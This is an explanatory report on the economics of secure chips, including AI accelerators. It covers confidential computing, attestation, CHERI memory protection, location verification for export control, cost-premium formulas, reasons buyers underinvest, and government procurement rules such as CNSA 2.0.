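# Policies for getting secure chips adopted despite their extra cost, and for checking that chip makers comply

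## What secure chips are and who would have to pay for them

A secure chip has built-in features, beyond what its main job needs, that protect data, resist tampering or prove the chip's state. The chip on a bank card, for example, holds a key that a thief should not be able to read even with the card in hand. Phones, laptops and servers also contain secure chips. The security features take design work and silicon, and some slow the chip down. A secure chip therefore carries a cost premium, which is the total extra cost to its maker and user compared with an otherwise equal chip without the features.

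In 2018 Miles Brundage and co-authors asked, in an appendix to a report on malicious uses of AI, whether secure chips could spread among the machines that train and run AI systems. One example was hardware that prevents anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original. They noted that secure processors tended to cost significantly more than insecure ones and that, as far as they knew, nobody had developed one specifically for AI. They asked what measures would encourage adoption, and suggested a reference implementation, a complete working design that vendors can copy. They also asked whether secure processors could become affordable, or whether policy could get people to use them despite the higher price. Another question was how to ensure compliance when vendors are in many countries and have reasons to hold back, including cost, the potential for surveillance and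 the legal implications of auditability. The legal worry is presumably that a chip that keeps a trustworthy record of its work also keeps evidence that a court or regulator may demand.

Some of this is out of date. Secure AI chips are now ordinary commercial products. By September 2025, Microsoft's and Google's clouds were renting out Nvidia H100s that could keep a customer's data secret from the cloud operator, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Apple uses the same kind of protection in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding to run on an Apple device. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the US House's annual defence bill now includes the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting smuggling. The questions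 about cost and compliance remain open.

### The features

Most of the other features depend on a root of trust, a small protected part of a chip that holds secret keys. When the chip powers up, the root of trust checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the first piece of software and lets it run only if the signature is valid. That software then checks the next piece. Many computers have a separate component for such work, the Trusted Platform Module, which CSIS's *Trusted Chips* describes as a microcontroller, or part of one, with built-in cryptographic features for securing hardware. Nvidia's data-centre chips check their own firmware in a similar way and block a return to older, vulnerable versions. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that these checks would hold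 against someone with physical access to the chip.

Confidential computing means running a program in a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner or operator cannot read. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, and confidential computing also protects data while a program is using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the operator's software never has. It also encrypts the link from the main processor to the AI accelerator (a chip specialised for training or running AI models) and the links between accelerators. *Confidential LLM Inference* points out that the earlier H100 did not encrypt its own memory. The fast links between H100s were also unencrypted, so protected traffic had to take a slower route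 through the host machine.

Remote attestation gives a distant customer a reason to believe that a chip is in its protected state. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded at launch and signs it with a key whose certificate traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends any secrets. On a Blackwell machine, the customer checks two such reports, one from the main processor and one from the accelerator. However, an attestation covers only what the chip measures. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer renting part of a machine built on Nvidia's B300 could confirm that the accelerators were in confidential mode, but not which version of the program managing the links between them was running or how the operator had configured it.

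Attestation also identifies software without showing whether it is well made. Many attacks exploit a bug that makes a program read or write memory outside the area it should be using. On an ordinary processor, a reference to memory is just a number, and the hardware does little to confine it within the program's own memory. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, attaches limits to every reference, and the hardware enforces them. The limits set which addresses the reference may reach and whether the program may read, write or execute what is stored there. If a program sets aside 64 bytes for a password and an attacker sends 65, the processor blocks the write of the last byte because it falls outside the limits. A hidden tag marks genuine references, so software cannot forge one. CHERI does not protect against physical attacks by someone who opens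 the device's case.

Tamper-resistant enclosures can help protect chips from physical attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some attackers, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice that an attack has happened. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for instance by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure. The paper reserves "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker can beat. A break-in can be detected with a fine electrical mesh around the hardware, or with radio waves inside the enclosure whose pattern changes when someone disturbs it. Most of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has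 to release heat while still keeping probes out. False alarms are also a nuisance in large clusters. If each accelerator's enclosure gave one every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 27 a day.

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key of its own, and the server measures the time taken. No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within

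distance ≤ 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A ten-millisecond reply therefore places the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and timing replies to several servers narrows the region. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot send it faster than light. Internet traffic is slower than light and takes detours, so some schemes convert delay into distance using typical network speeds. This gives a tighter but less safe estimate, because a chip on a fast private line looks closer than it is. Location verification also depends on protecting the chip's key. If the owner can read out the key and load it onto a second device, a device in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

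### Who benefits

These features have little in common economically. Confidential computing, remote attestation and CHERI mainly protect the buyer or the buyer's customers. An AI company that rents accelerators wants to keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the cloud operator and other tenants, and a bank wants the same for its clients' records. A cloud operator buys chips with confidential computing because such tenants will pay for it, or will go elsewhere without it. Some of the benefit goes to people who had no part in the purchase, since a stolen model or a hijacked server can harm them too. Buyers have little reason to count that benefit, so although they will buy some security, they will probably buy less than would be best for everyone.

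Location verification, by contrast, does little for a chip's owner, who already knows where the chip is. It benefits a government trying to enforce its export rules and whoever those rules protect, while giving the owner one more thing that can break and one more way information might leak. Without government intervention, chip makers therefore have little reason to supply it.

CNAS has done much to popularise the idea of building such features into AI chips. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where a rule required one, it had a current operating licence. A later CNAS working paper uses the now common term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a function in or beside an AI accelerator that helps verify or enforce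 a rule about where or how the accelerator is used. One such mechanism is location verification. Another would cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, to stop buyers from joining exported chips into a cluster large enough to train the most advanced models. A third, offline licensing, would give the chip an allowance of computation and slow or stop it when the allowance ran out. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a later proposal, would put checks of this kind on a separate processor in a sealed enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty, such as metering computation on the chip, were the least mature.

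CNAS argues that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have much of the necessary functionality, and that research into hardening it would also help AI companies guard their models. If so, governments would be asking for a modest extension of something buyers already want. The argument has considerable merit. The root of trust that proves to a bank that the right software is running can also sign a reply to a location server. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool announced in December 2025 for customers who want to monitor their chips across data centres, could also indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

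The overlap ends, however, when the chip's owner is the potential attacker. Chip security has historically protected the user's secrets, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, but a mechanism that enforces rules has to withstand a user who has physical access to the chip and can spend years attacking it. CNAS concedes that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. An AI company that fears thieves or disloyal staff in its own data centre might pay for some of that extra protection. Most buyers have no use for it, although a regulator would depend on it more than on any other part of the chip's security.

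Chip makers will sometimes install a restriction that no customer asked for, provided they profit from it. Intel already sells some processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a licence, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Nvidia might like a technical way to keep its cheaper gaming chips out of data centres, where its terms of service forbid them. But a foreign customer who suspects that an American accelerator contains a back door may buy a different one, and the maker will count that lost sale as part of the cost of security. The standard cautionary example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door through which officials could reach private data. CNAS cites it as the kind of mechanism to avoid.

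Where buyers already want a feature, a policy may only need to make it cheaper or make its quality easier to see. Where the feature benefits others, someone has to pay the buyer, compel the buyer, or offer the maker something valuable in exchange, such as permission to export. Someone also has to keep checking that the feature still works, because the user may want to disable it. A smuggler would want to disable a location check, for example, while a bank has no reason to disable the encryption that protects its own records.

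### From design to data centre

Many companies help make an accelerator, and each can make it more or less secure. The process often starts with Nvidia or AMD, both headquartered in California. Neither company designs everything on its chips. Designers license ready-made blocks from other firms, such as processor cores from Arm in Britain, or memory and network interfaces from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States. A root of trust in the chip itself has to be included during design, because no software update can add a circuit later. A careless or hostile supplier can also leave a weakness at this stage, in a block that the chip designer may never have examined closely.

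The designer then sends the layout, a file that gives the geometry of the transistors and wires, to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry for the leading AI chips is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which uses lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and materials from Japan. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), the designer has to trust that the file arrives safely, that nobody tampers with the wafers or with the masks that carry the pattern, and that the foundry builds exactly what the layout specifies. A malicious change at this stage can stay inactive until a condition chosen by the attacker triggers it, and software updates may not fix or fully detect it.

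Packaging, much of which also takes place in Taiwan, joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, mostly from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Each chip typically receives its own secret during manufacturing or testing. Attestation and location verification depend on this secret, so anyone who copies it then can impersonate the chip later. The connections between components are vulnerable too. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing the components so that they compare identifiers and stop working if someone has swapped one.

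Foxconn, Quanta and other Taiwanese companies build the packaged chips into servers at plants in countries including Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. They can fit sealed enclosures, but they could also load altered firmware, which a sound root of trust should catch. The cloud operator, perhaps an American company with a data centre in Malaysia, decides whether to switch on confidential computing, and it keeps the hardware in its building for years. Smugglers also divert chips at this stage. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a Malaysian shell company, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The user, say a German firm renting by the hour, sees only a signed report. The signature proves only that somebody with the right key signed the report, so the firm has to trust everyone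 who designed the chip, made it or handled the key.

Brundage and co-authors worried that vendors were scattered across countries. The supply chain for AI accelerators does cross many borders, but it has few companies at each step. CNAS concludes that only a small number of countries would need to coordinate to put a mechanism into every cutting-edge AI chip, and it names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the important partners for the United States. The burden on everyone else could also be light, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, by an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite. The 2018 report had suggested that specialised AI hardware might be easier to secure than computers in general. Ansari warns that the concentration of suppliers is fading while the least mature mechanisms still need years of development. Ilhan,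 Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, list that concentration and the complexity of manufacturing among the reasons why hardware integrity is difficult to verify. They found that none of the known countermeasures, from design through manufacturing, is sufficient alone, and they recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips on which a successful attack would do the most damage.

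## What security adds to the cost of a chip, and when buyers pay it

Chip makers pay part of the premium once, however many chips they sell. They have to design the security feature, fit it into the rest of the chip and test it, and they may pay a laboratory to certify the result. Other costs come with every chip. The feature may take up silicon or need extra components, and if it slows the chip down, a customer with a fixed amount of work has to buy more chips to get it done. The premium on one chip is therefore

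premium = *F*/*N* + *a* + *sP*

where *F* is the one-time cost, *N* the number of chips sold, *a* the cost of the added parts, *s* the slowdown and *P* the price of the chip. The slowdown is the extra time the chip needs for the same work, so 2% more time means 2% more chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that a security feature for a $30,000 AI accelerator costs $50 million to develop, adds $100 of parts to each chip and slows the chip by 2%, a loss worth $600 at that price. If the maker sells two million accelerators, development adds $25 per chip, and the total extra cost is $725, or 2.4% of the price. If it sells only 20,000, development adds $2,500 per chip, and the total rises to $3,200, or 10.7%.

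On an expensive chip that sells in large numbers, lost speed is most of the premium. Halving the development cost in the first case would save the buyer $12.50, while halving the slowdown would save $300. For a special secure version made for a single government, development is most of the premium, because its cost is spread over few units. On a $2 microcontroller, a 2% slowdown costs four cents, so ten cents' worth of extra silicon matters more.

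The development cost per chip depends on how many chips are sold. RSM UK's *CHERI Adoption and Diffusion Research* (2024), a study for the British government, estimates that developing a processor as complex as Arm's leading phone designs takes 200 to 300 engineer-years, or hundreds of millions of dollars. Spread over 200 million phones, $200 million would add $1 to the cost of each. The same study estimates the market for CHERI in UK defence at thousands or tens of thousands of processors, and spread over 10,000 processors, $200 million would be $20,000 each. These figures cover the whole processor, and a phone maker would pay most of that cost even without the added security. A defence ministry that wanted a chip nobody else was buying would have to pay all of it.

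The added silicon also takes up scarce space on the chip that other features could use. RSM UK points out that in a phone, the CHERI circuitry would compete with image processing, gaming power and battery life, which customers already ask for.

The formula excludes the cost of software changes, since the chip's users usually pay it. This is another one-time cost, which the software's owner can spread over all the machines that run the software.

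### Memory protection

CHERI and memory tagging both stop programs from misusing memory, but their costs differ greatly. Memory tagging, which Arm published as an extension to its processors in 2019, gives every 16 bytes of memory a four-bit tag and puts a tag in each reference. The hardware allows an access only if the two tags match. The tags take up about 3% of the memory they protect. Because there are only sixteen possible tags, a bad reference will sometimes match by chance, which can't happen with CHERI's limits.

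*Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) compared memory tagging and CHERI on databases. Tagging ran on a commercial 192-core server and CHERI on Morello, a four-core prototype board from Arm, and each machine was tested with and without protection. Tagging reduced speed by about 10% and CHERI mostly by 20 to 60%, but the loss depended heavily on the program. On Redis, a simple database that spends much of its time on other things, the average loss was 1% with tagging and 5% with CHERI. On LevelDB, with the data held in memory, it was 7% and 53%. For a buyer choosing a $1,000 processor to run LevelDB, the lost speed would be worth $70 with tagging and $530 with CHERI.

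CHERI slows programs down mainly because its references are large. Each takes 128 bits plus a validity bit instead of the usual 64, so only half as many fit in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Programs that constantly follow or rewrite references slow down most. Inserting an entry into one kind of tree-shaped index took three times as long, and passing items through a queue shared by two threads took more than nine times as long in the worst case.

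It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a commercial CHERI chip, because Morello is experimental and its external data path is still 64 bits wide. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, say CHERI's performance impact is understudied because researchers have lacked a simulator detailed enough to compare designs, and they have released one.

Better designs can reduce how much security features slow a chip. Basic CHERI does not stop a program from using memory it has already given up, which is a common source of attacks. *CHERI-D* (2026) tested a new way to prevent this on a prototype built from reprogrammable hardware. The new method added an average of 1.6% to running time on standard processor benchmarks, compared with 13.3% and 5.8% for two earlier methods. On the SQLite database, however, it added about 6%, only slightly less than the 7% added by the older method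 tested there.

Apple has made the largest commercial commitment to memory tagging so far. In 2025 it turned on a strengthened version by default in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, for the core of the operating system and more than 70 other system programs. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the work took five years, and Apple devoted more processor area, processor speed and memory to security in the new chips than in any before them. Apple reports minimal performance impact but gives no percentage. It limited the overhead by using tags only where software could not provide the protection. Its memory allocator, the program that hands out memory, already keeps different types of data apart, so the hardware needs to check tags only for small items within a type. The engineers then estimated how many checks the phone would make and designed the processor to handle that load.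 A company that buys its processors from one firm and its operating system from another could not easily do this.

### Confidential computing

The best-measured drawback of security on AI accelerators is the performance lost to confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* ran the same models on one machine with eight Nvidia B200s, first with the protection on and then off. Well-configured systems that answered users' requests lost 1 to 3% of their throughput, while standard software, as shipped, lost 30 to 40%. Training on eight accelerators lost 10 to 13%.

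Most of the 30 to 40% loss comes from delays in sending commands and copying results, not from encrypting the data itself. When a model produces text, the main processor sends the accelerator a long series of small commands for each step, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command. One popular program sent about 185 commands per step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a bundle reduces this delay. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the time with protection from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times. Another popular program lost 34 to 39% because the protection made the accelerator wait after each step while results were copied back. Patches from Nvidia let the copying overlap with computation again, which cut the loss to below 1% on a single accelerator.

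Encrypting traffic between accelerators takes 10 to 18% of the links' bandwidth, and no patch removes this overhead. Training exchanges a lot of data this way, and the benchmark attributes all of the 10 to 13% performance loss in training to that traffic. Copying data from the host machine to an accelerator was also about fifteen times slower on protected machines. This hardly matters to a company that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but it matters more to one that keeps swapping models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found unprotected machines faster when models were swapped.

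For a $30,000 accelerator, a loss of 1 to 3% is worth roughly $300 to $900, and the training loss is worth $3,300 to $4,500. A loss of 35% is worth about $16,000, more than half the price of the chip, because an accelerator that does 35% less work per hour needs 54% more time for the same job. Software settings therefore account for most of the difference between a trivial premium and a prohibitive one, and a customer can get them wrong. Employees of Confidential.ai ran the benchmark. The company appears to have a commercial interest in low figures, but they say Nvidia reports a similar result for well-configured systems. They did not measure the time taken by attestation or the overhead of links between separate machines, which large training runs need.

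Confidential computing slows a chip down, but customers who do not want it can leave it off. Its largest drawback therefore affects only the customers who value the protection, which makes the feature much easier to accept. A mechanism that enforces export rules cannot be optional in this way, because smugglers would turn it off.

### Tamper-resistant enclosures

Published prices for sealing an AI accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure are hard to find because the product does not yet exist. O'Gara and colleagues list cost among the open questions. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, offers only a rough guess at the added cost AI developers would tolerate: 1 to 2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political or corporate backing. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $300 to $600, $1,500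 and $6,000 respectively. An actual enclosure may cost more or less than these budgets.

The closest existing products to secure chips are sealed devices for cryptography. Petrie and Aarne count four with the highest rating under the American standard for such devices, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them. An accelerator is harder to seal because it produces so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200.

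Repairs may cost more than the enclosure. A sealed unit should stay closed for security, so the owner loses the use of any part that fails. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing many accelerators together with some spares. If a unit needed one spare for every twenty working accelerators, the spares alone would add 5% to the cost, which is Petrie and Aarne's whole budget for a feature that regulation requires. Sealing each accelerator separately avoids the need for shared spares, but requires an enclosure designed for each type of accelerator.

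### What it takes to move software

The best evidence on software costs comes from a trial run by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and described in *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025). Fifteen teams from companies and universities each received a Morello board and had up to 12 months to move software of their choice to it. Funding was up to £100,000 per project, according to RSM UK. The teams picked software relevant to defence, including drone controls, a smart camera, a vehicle monitoring system and the core of an operating system. Faily, who works at the laboratory, analysed their final reports and found six types of blocker, which slowed the work and in many cases forced teams to cut back their plans.

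Dependencies were one blocker. Most software relies on other people's software, and much of that had never run on CHERI. One team needed two standard Python packages for scientific computing that nobody had ported. Instructions were also out of date, scattered over several websites or written for people who already knew the answer, a blocker Faily calls the knowledge premium. Programmers also had to do without utilities such as their usual editors and analysis tools, and one team could find its bugs only by making the program print messages as it ran.

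Performance was a blocker for some teams. A widely used communication framework at times lost 35% of its throughput, though the teams could not tell whether CHERI, the prototype board or their own changes caused the loss. The platform was also unstable, with boards resetting themselves and faulty drivers crashing the operating system. The last blocker was technical debt, meaning old shortcuts in the code that now had to be fixed. For example, a common build tool uses the size of references to tell whether a computer is 32-bit or 64-bit, and CHERI's 128-bit references broke this check.

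The teams also found that CHERI's tools caught memory errors other tools had missed, and that the quality of the code generally improved. Most programs needed few changes. In a library of 216,650 lines, one team added ten lines to set up the tools and changed 39 others. Meignan--Masson and colleagues moved the database Redis, which has 281,000 lines, by adding 140 lines and removing 33. They could not move MySQL, another database, because it depends on an encryption library that nobody had adapted to CHERI's full protection.

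Line counts are therefore a poor guide to cost. As Faily notes, a team may spend a long time finding the few lines that need to change. The trial offers no better measure, because the laboratory decided that the projects were too varied to compare numerically. It does show that many of the costs fall on whoever goes first. Once somebody adapts the encryption library or writes a decent manual, everyone else can use it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to do the work.

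### Why worthwhile features go unbought

Let *b* be the benefit of a security feature to the buyer, in dollars per chip, and *e* the external benefit, which goes to people other than the buyer and seller. A buyer who knows these figures will pay for the feature if

*b* ≥ premium,

while society as a whole gains if

*b* + *e* ≥ premium.

Policy is useful when the premium is between *b* and *b* + *e*. If the premium is below *b*, buyers will pay it without help. If it is above *b* + *e*, the feature costs more than it is worth to everyone combined, and a government that forces people to buy it makes them poorer.

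If the security feature on the accelerator with the $725 premium is worth $500 to the buyer and $400 to others, society would gain $175 from each sale, but the buyer would lose $225 and so declines. If the maker could sell only 20,000 chips, the premium would be $3,200, more than the feature is worth to the buyer and others combined. For location verification, the buyer's own benefit *b* is close to zero, so almost any premium is too high for the buyer, whatever the benefit to others. RSM UK found that in ordinary computer security, too, the people who suffer from a breach are typically not the ones who chose the security features.

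Buyers may also turn down a feature that would benefit them because they cannot tell whether it works. Suppose real protection is worth $1,000 to a buyer and half the chips sold as secure have it, but buyers cannot tell which. A sensible buyer will pay only $500 extra. A maker that spends an extra $725 per chip to provide real protection then loses money on every sale and drops the feature, while makers of sham versions stay. As buyers notice that fewer chips have real protection, they offer even less. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using bad used cars, or "lemons", as his example. Faily warns that expertise about CHERI could also become a market for lemons, since customers who know little about CHERI cannot judge the people who offer to help them.

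The third obstacle is that chip makers will not produce a chip that has no software, while developers will not write software for a chip that nobody sells. Low volume makes the problem worse by raising the price. In the first example, suppose the feature is worth $1,000 to each of two million buyers. If all of them buy it, the premium is $725 and everyone is better off, but if only 20,000 do, the premium is $3,200 and nobody wants it. These buyers need only assurance that the others will buy too, because they already understand the feature and no external benefit is involved. A government might have to provide that assurance just once, whereas an external benefit usually calls for a lasting payment or rule.

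In *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), Adam Hastings and Simha Sethumadhavan argued that hardware stays insecure more because everyone involved tries to avoid the cost of security than because technical solutions are lacking. One of their cases was Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Apple's account supports their argument. Apple reported that no consumer operating system had solved one variant of Spectre, because the general fixes slowed processors too much. Apple instead used a partial defence that barely slows the processor.

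### Who has paid

RSM UK studied why companies were not adopting CHERI even after the British government had paid for a working prototype, and found that the main barriers were economic. Interviewees agreed that none of the big phone platforms was likely to ask for CHERI in its next processors, and that Arm had no reason to add it without being asked. Someone in telecoms said, "we cannot provide security in a business that doesn't make money". The table gives the study's view of five markets as of April 2024.

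| Market | Reasons to pay | Reasons not to | Outlook for CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded and connected devices | Simple, cheap processors; often little old software to change | Thin margins on consumer goods | First adopter, perhaps in 2–3 years |
| Defence | Strong need for security; will pay extra for small runs | Too few chips to interest a commercial designer | At least 5 years |
| Telecoms equipment | Costly equipment; less spending on software patches | Low margins; at least 5 years between hardware replacements | Unlikely within 5 years |
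| Cars | Safety and legal liability | Many suppliers; new technology takes 5–8 years | Unlikely within 5 years |
| Phones | Development cost spread over huge volumes | Competition for chip space; vast amounts of existing software | Low likelihood in the near term |

Expected adoption depends more on the extra cost of security than on its benefit. Although a hacked car can kill people, the study expected the technology to reach embedded devices first, because they have simpler processors and less software to rewrite. The evidence is limited because few companies answered the survey, and many of the interviewees had taken part in the government's CHERI programme, so they probably knew more about the technology and liked it better than most. It is also too early to judge the forecast for embedded devices. In October 2026 Meignan--Masson and colleagues still described CHERI as available only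 on research hardware. By 2024 Codasip, a European processor design company, had launched a commercial design with CHERI without support from the government programme, hoping to be first in the market, but one supplier's launch is weak evidence of how many customers will adopt it.

Apple did add hardware memory protection to its phones less than two years after the study, though of the cheaper kind, and apparently no government required it. Apple says the vast majority of iPhone users will never face the attacks it guards against, which come from spyware makers who spend millions of dollars to break into a few people's phones. The benefit to a typical buyer is therefore small, but the premium is probably small too, because Apple can spread the development cost over a whole generation of phones and has kept the slowdown low. Apple also designs the processor and writes the operating system,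 so it didn't have to wait for another company to support the protection. A reputation for security also helps it sell phones, even to people no spyware maker would target.

Google instead offered memory tagging to users who sign up for its programme for people at high risk, so that only the people with the most to gain accept the slowdown. Apple, a competitor, considers Google's version less effective because it is less closely integrated with the operating system. An opt-in also does not protect people who do not realise that they are targets.

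These cases limit the argument for intervention because they show that some firms will pay for security unprompted, especially when they control both the chip and its software. Nvidia is in a similar position with confidential computing because it designs the accelerators, writes their drivers and supplied the patches that removed most of the slowdown. The cases also show that a feature can fail to sell because something cheaper does much of the same job. CHERI gives stronger protection than memory tagging, but a buyer will ask whether the extra protection is worth the extra cost. For a new product with no old code, writing the software in a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors, may be cheaper than either.

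A government that wants to step in has to estimate *b* and *e*, but the evidence for them is weak. Advocates of memory protection often cite Microsoft and Google, which reported that about 70% of their security problems came from memory errors. Meignan--Masson and colleagues used a language model to sort 87,934 problem reports, mostly ordinary bugs, from seven open-source databases, and it attributed 7.8% to memory errors. Among the 1,448 published security vulnerabilities, the share was 6.4%. They treat these as rough estimates because they did not check the model's answers against a known sample and MySQL withholds sensitive reports. Faily adds that CHERI, as normally set up, seems to prevent only two of the ten most important types of software weakness. These figures estimate only how many flaws a feature might stop, and a regulator would also need to know how much harm each flaw does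 and to whom. That harm is even harder to express in dollars per chip for AI accelerators, where it might be a stolen model or a cluster of smuggled chips.

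## Government procurement rules

A government can refuse to buy any computer that lacks a particular security feature. It then pays the extra cost on its own purchases, but unlike a private buyer, it has some reason to consider the benefit to others. Supporters of such rules usually hope that other customers will get the feature too, because a chip maker may find it cheaper to put the feature in every chip than to keep a separate model for the government.

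### What a purchasing rule contains

A purchasing rule needs a specification exact enough for a bidder to know whether a chip meets it. A rule that asked only for "secure processors" would lead to disputes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) avoids these by naming the required algorithms. Its current list, CNSA 2.0, applies to national security systems, which include computers that handle classified information. The agency explains in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (NSA, 2024) that a large quantum computer could break the methods now widely used to exchange keys and sign software. CNSA 2.0 replaces them with post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary chips and should also withstand quantum computers. Products must exchange keys with ML-KEM-1024 and sign with ML-DSA-87 or, for software and firmware only, one of two other approved schemes.

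Much of this concerns software, but the list also affects chip design because the root of trust often uses the same method of checking signatures for the life of the device. The NSA therefore wanted makers to start with firmware signatures, in some cases by 2025. In a notice of 2 December, the NSA (2026) warned that buyers may be unable to update a root of trust after purchase and may have to replace the hardware.

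The bidder also has to supply evidence. Commercial security products for these systems need an evaluation under a US programme called NIAP, and their cryptography typically needs validation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This evidence helps against sham security, because an agency that cannot judge a chip itself can at least buy one that a laboratory has examined.

Deadlines have to leave makers time to design new hardware and laboratories time to test it. The American dates come from the NSA's policy, the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (signed by the White House in June 2026), and NIAP's timetable, which the testing laboratory atsec summarises in *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*.

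| Date | National security systems | Most sensitive civilian federal systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 | |
| 1 January 2028 | NIAP accepts only compliant products for evaluation | |
| 1 January 2029 | NIAP adds only compliant products to its approved list | |
| 31 December 2030 | Agencies must have phased out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 | Post-quantum key exchange required |
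| 31 December 2031 | Use of CNSA 2.0 algorithms required | Post-quantum signatures required |

The purchasing deadline comes before the evidence deadlines. During 2027 and 2028 a product can join the approved list without meeting the purchasing rule, so a buyer can't rely on the list alone. NIAP will try to shorten the wait by giving compliant products priority for testing.

The effect of a procurement rule depends on how easily buyers can get waivers. The committee behind the NSA's policy revoked eight years' worth of waivers when it updated the policy in 2024. Owners of systems that did not meet even the older list had 90 days to ask for a new waiver or six months to comply. However, each of the NSA's later deadlines still allows for exceptions with the words "unless otherwise noted".

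Buyers also look for cheaper ways to comply. *DOW Seeks Input on Software-Based Post-Quantum Encryption* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was looking for post-quantum encryption that would not require new or modified radios and cryptographic cards. This is sensible for equipment already in the field, but it removes some of the demand for new hardware that the deadlines would otherwise create. Software also cannot repair a root of trust whose checking algorithm cannot be changed.

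An exact specification can also turn out to be wrong. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, in the same week as the NSA's December notice, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the method posed no practical break, but that it had become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. A rule that fixed one algorithm permanently in silicon would put the same weakness in every chip. To avoid this, the NSA asks for spare memory and processing power so that later algorithms will fit. This spare capacity adds to the premium and may never be needed.

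### One version or two

Whether other customers get the feature depends on the maker's costs. Suppose the government buys *g* chips and everyone else buys *n*. The maker has to pay for developing the feature and for the extra parts in the government's chips whether or not it includes the feature in the other chips, so neither cost affects that choice.

If the maker puts the feature in every chip, it loses *v* on each of the *n* chips sold to others. Here *v* is the cost of the added parts and lost speed, less anything those customers will pay for the feature. If it leaves the feature out of their chips, it has to keep a second version, which costs *D* in extra design, testing, stock and support. It will sell one secure version to everyone if

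*vn* < *D*.

Suppose a chip sells a million units, 50,000 of them to the government, and a second version would cost $20 million. Including a feature in every chip is cheaper than making a second version if the feature's net cost, *v*, is below about $21 per chip, which is $20 million divided by the 950,000 chips sold to other customers. At $10 per chip, the feature would cost $9.5 million on those 950,000, so the maker would include it in every chip. The $30,000 accelerator in the earlier example had $100 of added parts and a slowdown worth $600. If other customers would pay nothing for the feature, *v* is $700 and including it everywhere would cost $665 million, so the maker would produce a separate model for the government.

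A special model made only for the government would raise the premium it pays per chip. If the $50 million development cost is spread over all one million chips, it adds $50 to the other $700 in added cost per chip, for a premium of $750. If that cost and the $20 million for a second version are spread over only the government's 50,000 chips, they add $1,400 per chip, and the premium rises to $2,100, or 7% of the price.

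Unless a feature is nearly free, a purchasing rule is least likely to spread it to the most popular chips, because *v* applies to every chip while *D* stays roughly the same. If other customers bought 1.9 million chips, the break-even point would fall to about $10.50.

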